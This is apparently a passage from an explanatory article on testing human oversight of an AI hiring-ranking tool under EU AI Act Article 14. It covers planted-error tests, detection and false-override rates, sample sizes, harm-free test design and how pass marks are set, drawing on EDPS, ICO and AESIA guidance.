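The fourth precondition was not met in Poland's public employment service, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A test that only asked advisers to point out wrong classifications would have missed the managers' influence, so the test has to record what overseers do as well as what they notice.

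Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what. When they applied it to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. A company can find this kind of problem by filling in the template. But a completed template doesn't show how many errors the overseers catch, and the researchers regard evaluating oversight in practice as an unsolved problem.

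### How to run a test

The company first has to define a harmful error. For the ranking tool, it might be a "low fit" label on an applicant who meets every written requirement for the job. Moving someone from 9th place to 12th would not count. The company should base the definition on its risk analysis, so that the test covers known faults, such as low scores for people with career breaks.

The test must also include people whom the tool wrongly rejects. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate but in practice concentrates on those the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. He might do very well in a test with only green candidates.

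Next, the company needs cases with known answers. It can use old applications that experts have checked, or plant errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The provider builds this mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and in later training. In one of the guide's examples, the system proposes an amount of family aid that doesn't match the family's income and needs. The official has to mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount.

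Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Airport security officers miss a larger share of the weapons in X-ray images when weapons are rare, and recruiters may well do the same with errors.

The recruiters should then work through the cases under their normal workload, with the usual screen, targets and override form. If they normally have 45 seconds per application, a test that allows four minutes measures a different arrangement. Running both versions would show the chain how much difference the extra time makes. The recruiters should know that the company runs tests, but not which cases are part of a test.

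For each case, the company records what the recruiter decided and how long she took. Afterwards it can ask her about the errors she missed. If she never opened the CV, she may need more time, but if she read the certificate and didn't recognise it, she needs training. The company then changes the design or the working conditions and repeats the test with new cases, since the old ones would partly test her memory. Preferably, it makes one change at a time so that it can tell which one helped.

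An update to the tool is another reason to repeat the test. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS tells EU institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures with every update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

### What to measure

Three rates describe the result:

- **Detection rate** = wrong outputs that the overseer overrides ÷ all wrong outputs
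- **False override rate** = sound outputs that she overrides ÷ all sound outputs
- **Override rate** = all outputs that she overrides ÷ all outputs

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check the full set. Assume that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a correct one always creates an error.

| | AI alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
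|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound outputs overridden | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| False override rate | 0% | 40 ÷ 950 = 4.2% | 0 ÷ 950 = 0% |
| Errors left | 50 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

Reviewer A overrides more than twice as many outputs as Reviewer B but leaves more errors than the tool does alone. A's override rate equals the tool's error rate of 5%, which a manager might take as a sign of precision. But A wrongly overrides 40 correct outputs, so A would have to catch more than 40 of the tool's 50 errors, or over 80%, to leave fewer errors than the tool does alone.

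The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), also warns that human intervention can worsen a system's results, either through automation bias or because people reject its suggestions on principle. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Their 5% override rate is the same as Reviewer A's, but it doesn't show whether they also made the system's results worse.

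The rates also count every error equally, so the company should calculate separate rates for the most harmful kinds. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a review of individual cases. For Reviewer A, someone would read the 40 false overrides to see whether they share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of what the score means.

### How many errors to plant

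A detection rate measured in a small test can be far from the true rate. The usual formula for the number of planted errors needed is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the expected detection rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 errors. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many, about 384. With only 20 planted errors, a recruiter who catches 14 has a measured rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

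If errors make up 5% of the cases, a test with 96 errors needs 1,920 cases, which take 64 hours to review at two minutes each. The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If eight recruiters all review the same 12 errors, the company has 96 results, but they depend heavily on how hard those 12 are to spot.

A small employer that receives 200 applications a year can't learn much from its tool's real errors. At a 5% error rate, the tool would make ten errors a year, so collecting 96 would take almost a decade, and somebody would have to recheck every application to find them. But a test of just ten errors can still reveal a serious failure. A recruiter who normally catches half of all errors would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 tests, so a score of zero is strong evidence that something is wrong. A score of five is much less informative, since the true catch rate could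 be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

The provider is better placed to run the large test, using recruiters from several customers, and can then supply a short set of test cases with the tool. This fits the division of work in the AESIA guide. The small employer would still need to try the cases on its own staff, because the provider's result is a poor guide to how well a recruiter with other duties, such as answering the phone, will catch errors. If the employer plants 12 errors a month, it will have planted 96 after eight months, and it can combine the results if neither the tool nor the staff has changed much.

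### Planting errors without harming anyone

If a test makes the ranking tool score a real applicant too low and the recruiter doesn't notice, the applicant loses a chance at the job because of the test. AESIA therefore restricts the forced error mode to test environments. The EDPS checklist is less strict and recommends introducing anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't harm individuals or the operators' performance.

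Airports test security officers during live work by projecting a fictional weapon onto the X-ray image of a bag. The software then shows the officer straight away whether she caught it. The EDPS presents the method as a way to keep overseers attentive. It works at airports partly because missing a fictional weapon endangers nobody and the test delays the passenger by a few seconds at most.

The closest equivalent in hiring is an invented applicant with a wrong score. This applicant could still take an interview place from a real person, so the software has to remove the entry before the recruiter settles the shortlist, and hold all invitations and rejections until then. If the tool ranks applicants against one another, the invented applicant must not affect anyone else's score. Falsifying a real applicant's score is not acceptable while a decision still depends on it. A wrong insulin dose,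 another of AESIA's examples, is also unacceptable in live use and should be tested in a simulation.

Applications for vacancies that the chain has already filled are safer still, because those decisions are final. But recruiters will know that their answers won't affect anyone, which may make them less careful, or more careful if they feel watched. The chain could sensibly start with old applications and add invented ones to live work only once the recruiters do reasonably well.

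The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, suggests a harsher exercise in which the organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information when she disagrees with the AI. This could show whether she stands by a correct judgement, but in a live case it might lead her to abandon one, so this exercise too should stay in the test environment.

The recruiters also need protection. If the chain disciplines them for missing planted errors, they have a reason to override every doubtful score, as Reviewer A seems to do. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an analysis of their causes, not "scapegoating". The chain could use individual results for training and give managers only the team's figures.

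### When nobody knows the right answer

Some errors in hiring are indisputable, such as when the tool misreads a date or overlooks a licence that the job requires. For most applications, though, nobody can say for certain whether the applicant should have been invited to interview.

The company can ask three experienced recruiters to judge applications independently, without seeing the tool's scores, and test only with the applications on which they agree. If they agree on 60 out of 100, those 60 are probably the easier ones, so the detection rate will look better than it is in daily work. The recruiters may also share a prejudice. If all three distrust career breaks, they will agree with the tool when it wrongly marks applicants down for them. The EDPS advises giving operators criteria for a good decision where no objective truth exists, and the panel should use the same criteria.

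The company can test for discrimination without knowing the right decision for each applicant. It can create pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and give the two versions to different recruiters. If the tool ranks the version with the break lower, and recruiters reject it more often by about the same margin as the tool alone would have, their oversight has not corrected the bias.

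It is harder to decide what would be fair across all applicants. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that fairness has several definitions and that a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. For example, inviting equal shares of men and women may conflict with inviting everyone above the same score. The company has to choose a definition and give its reasons before it can count departures from that definition as errors.

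The chain could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have rejected. This gives them an extra chance and may reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. An interview is only another human judgement, but it doesn't depend on the tool's score.

### Who should set the pass mark

Neither the Act nor any regulator has set a minimum detection rate. AESIA's guide has no pass mark, and the EDPS checklist has no thresholds. The EDPS also says that its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. The ICO asks organisations to document a target accuracy and a tolerance but lets them choose the figures. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, but the heading doesn't show whether the final text will contain a number.

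*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, a company could present any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. For example, a company that measures a detection rate of 35% could then declare that 30% was enough.

For now, the provider has to set the pass mark itself when it plans its tests under Article 9. It can start from the number of harmful errors it will accept. If the tool makes 50 harmful errors in 1,000 outputs and the provider decides that at most 10 may reach applicants, recruiters must catch 80% of the errors. If better training data cuts the errors to 20, catching 50% is enough. Improving the tool may be easier than finding recruiters who catch four errors out of five. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production.

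The company should also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. A team that catches 77 of 96 planted errors just reaches 80%, but its true rate could be as low as 71%. A cautious provider would require the lower estimate to be at least 80%.

A provider that sets its own pass mark has an interest in setting it low. Standards bodies could reduce this problem by fixing the test method, including how to select cases and report uncertainty, so that authorities can compare results. They could hardly set one pass mark for every use, because missing a tumour is worse than missing a good warehouse applicant. Deciding how many wrongful rejections are acceptable is not a technical question, so public authorities should set the pass mark for each use after hearing from the people who bear the risk.

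It already seems defensible to require, at a minimum, that people leave no more harmful errors than the tool would alone. Reviewer B meets that standard and Reviewer A does not.

### What an inspector could examine

A market surveillance authority that visits in 2029 could learn much from a test report, especially if the company dated its plan before the test began. The plan would state what counts as a harmful error, where the cases come from, how many there are, and what the pass mark is and why. The results would show how each planted case turned out, which version of the tool the recruiters used and how much time they had. The file should also include failed tests. A record that detection rose from 35% to 70% after the company redesigned the screen is more convincing than a single good result, which may be the best of several attempts.

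A company could follow existing guidance and still have none of this. AESIA lists 32 kinds of document that can support compliance with Article 14. The list includes a manual describing the forced error mode, but no report of how people performed in it.

The deployer should keep its own test reports for at least as long as it uses that version of the tool, since the six-month minimum for keeping logs would often expire before an inspection. It can replace recruiters' names in the reports with codes. The EDPS describes a proposal for organisations to publish the results of their oversight tests, which would let job applicants and researchers see them.

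If the company keeps some test cases that no recruiter has seen, the inspector can check the report by asking whoever is on shift to review them and comparing the results with the file.
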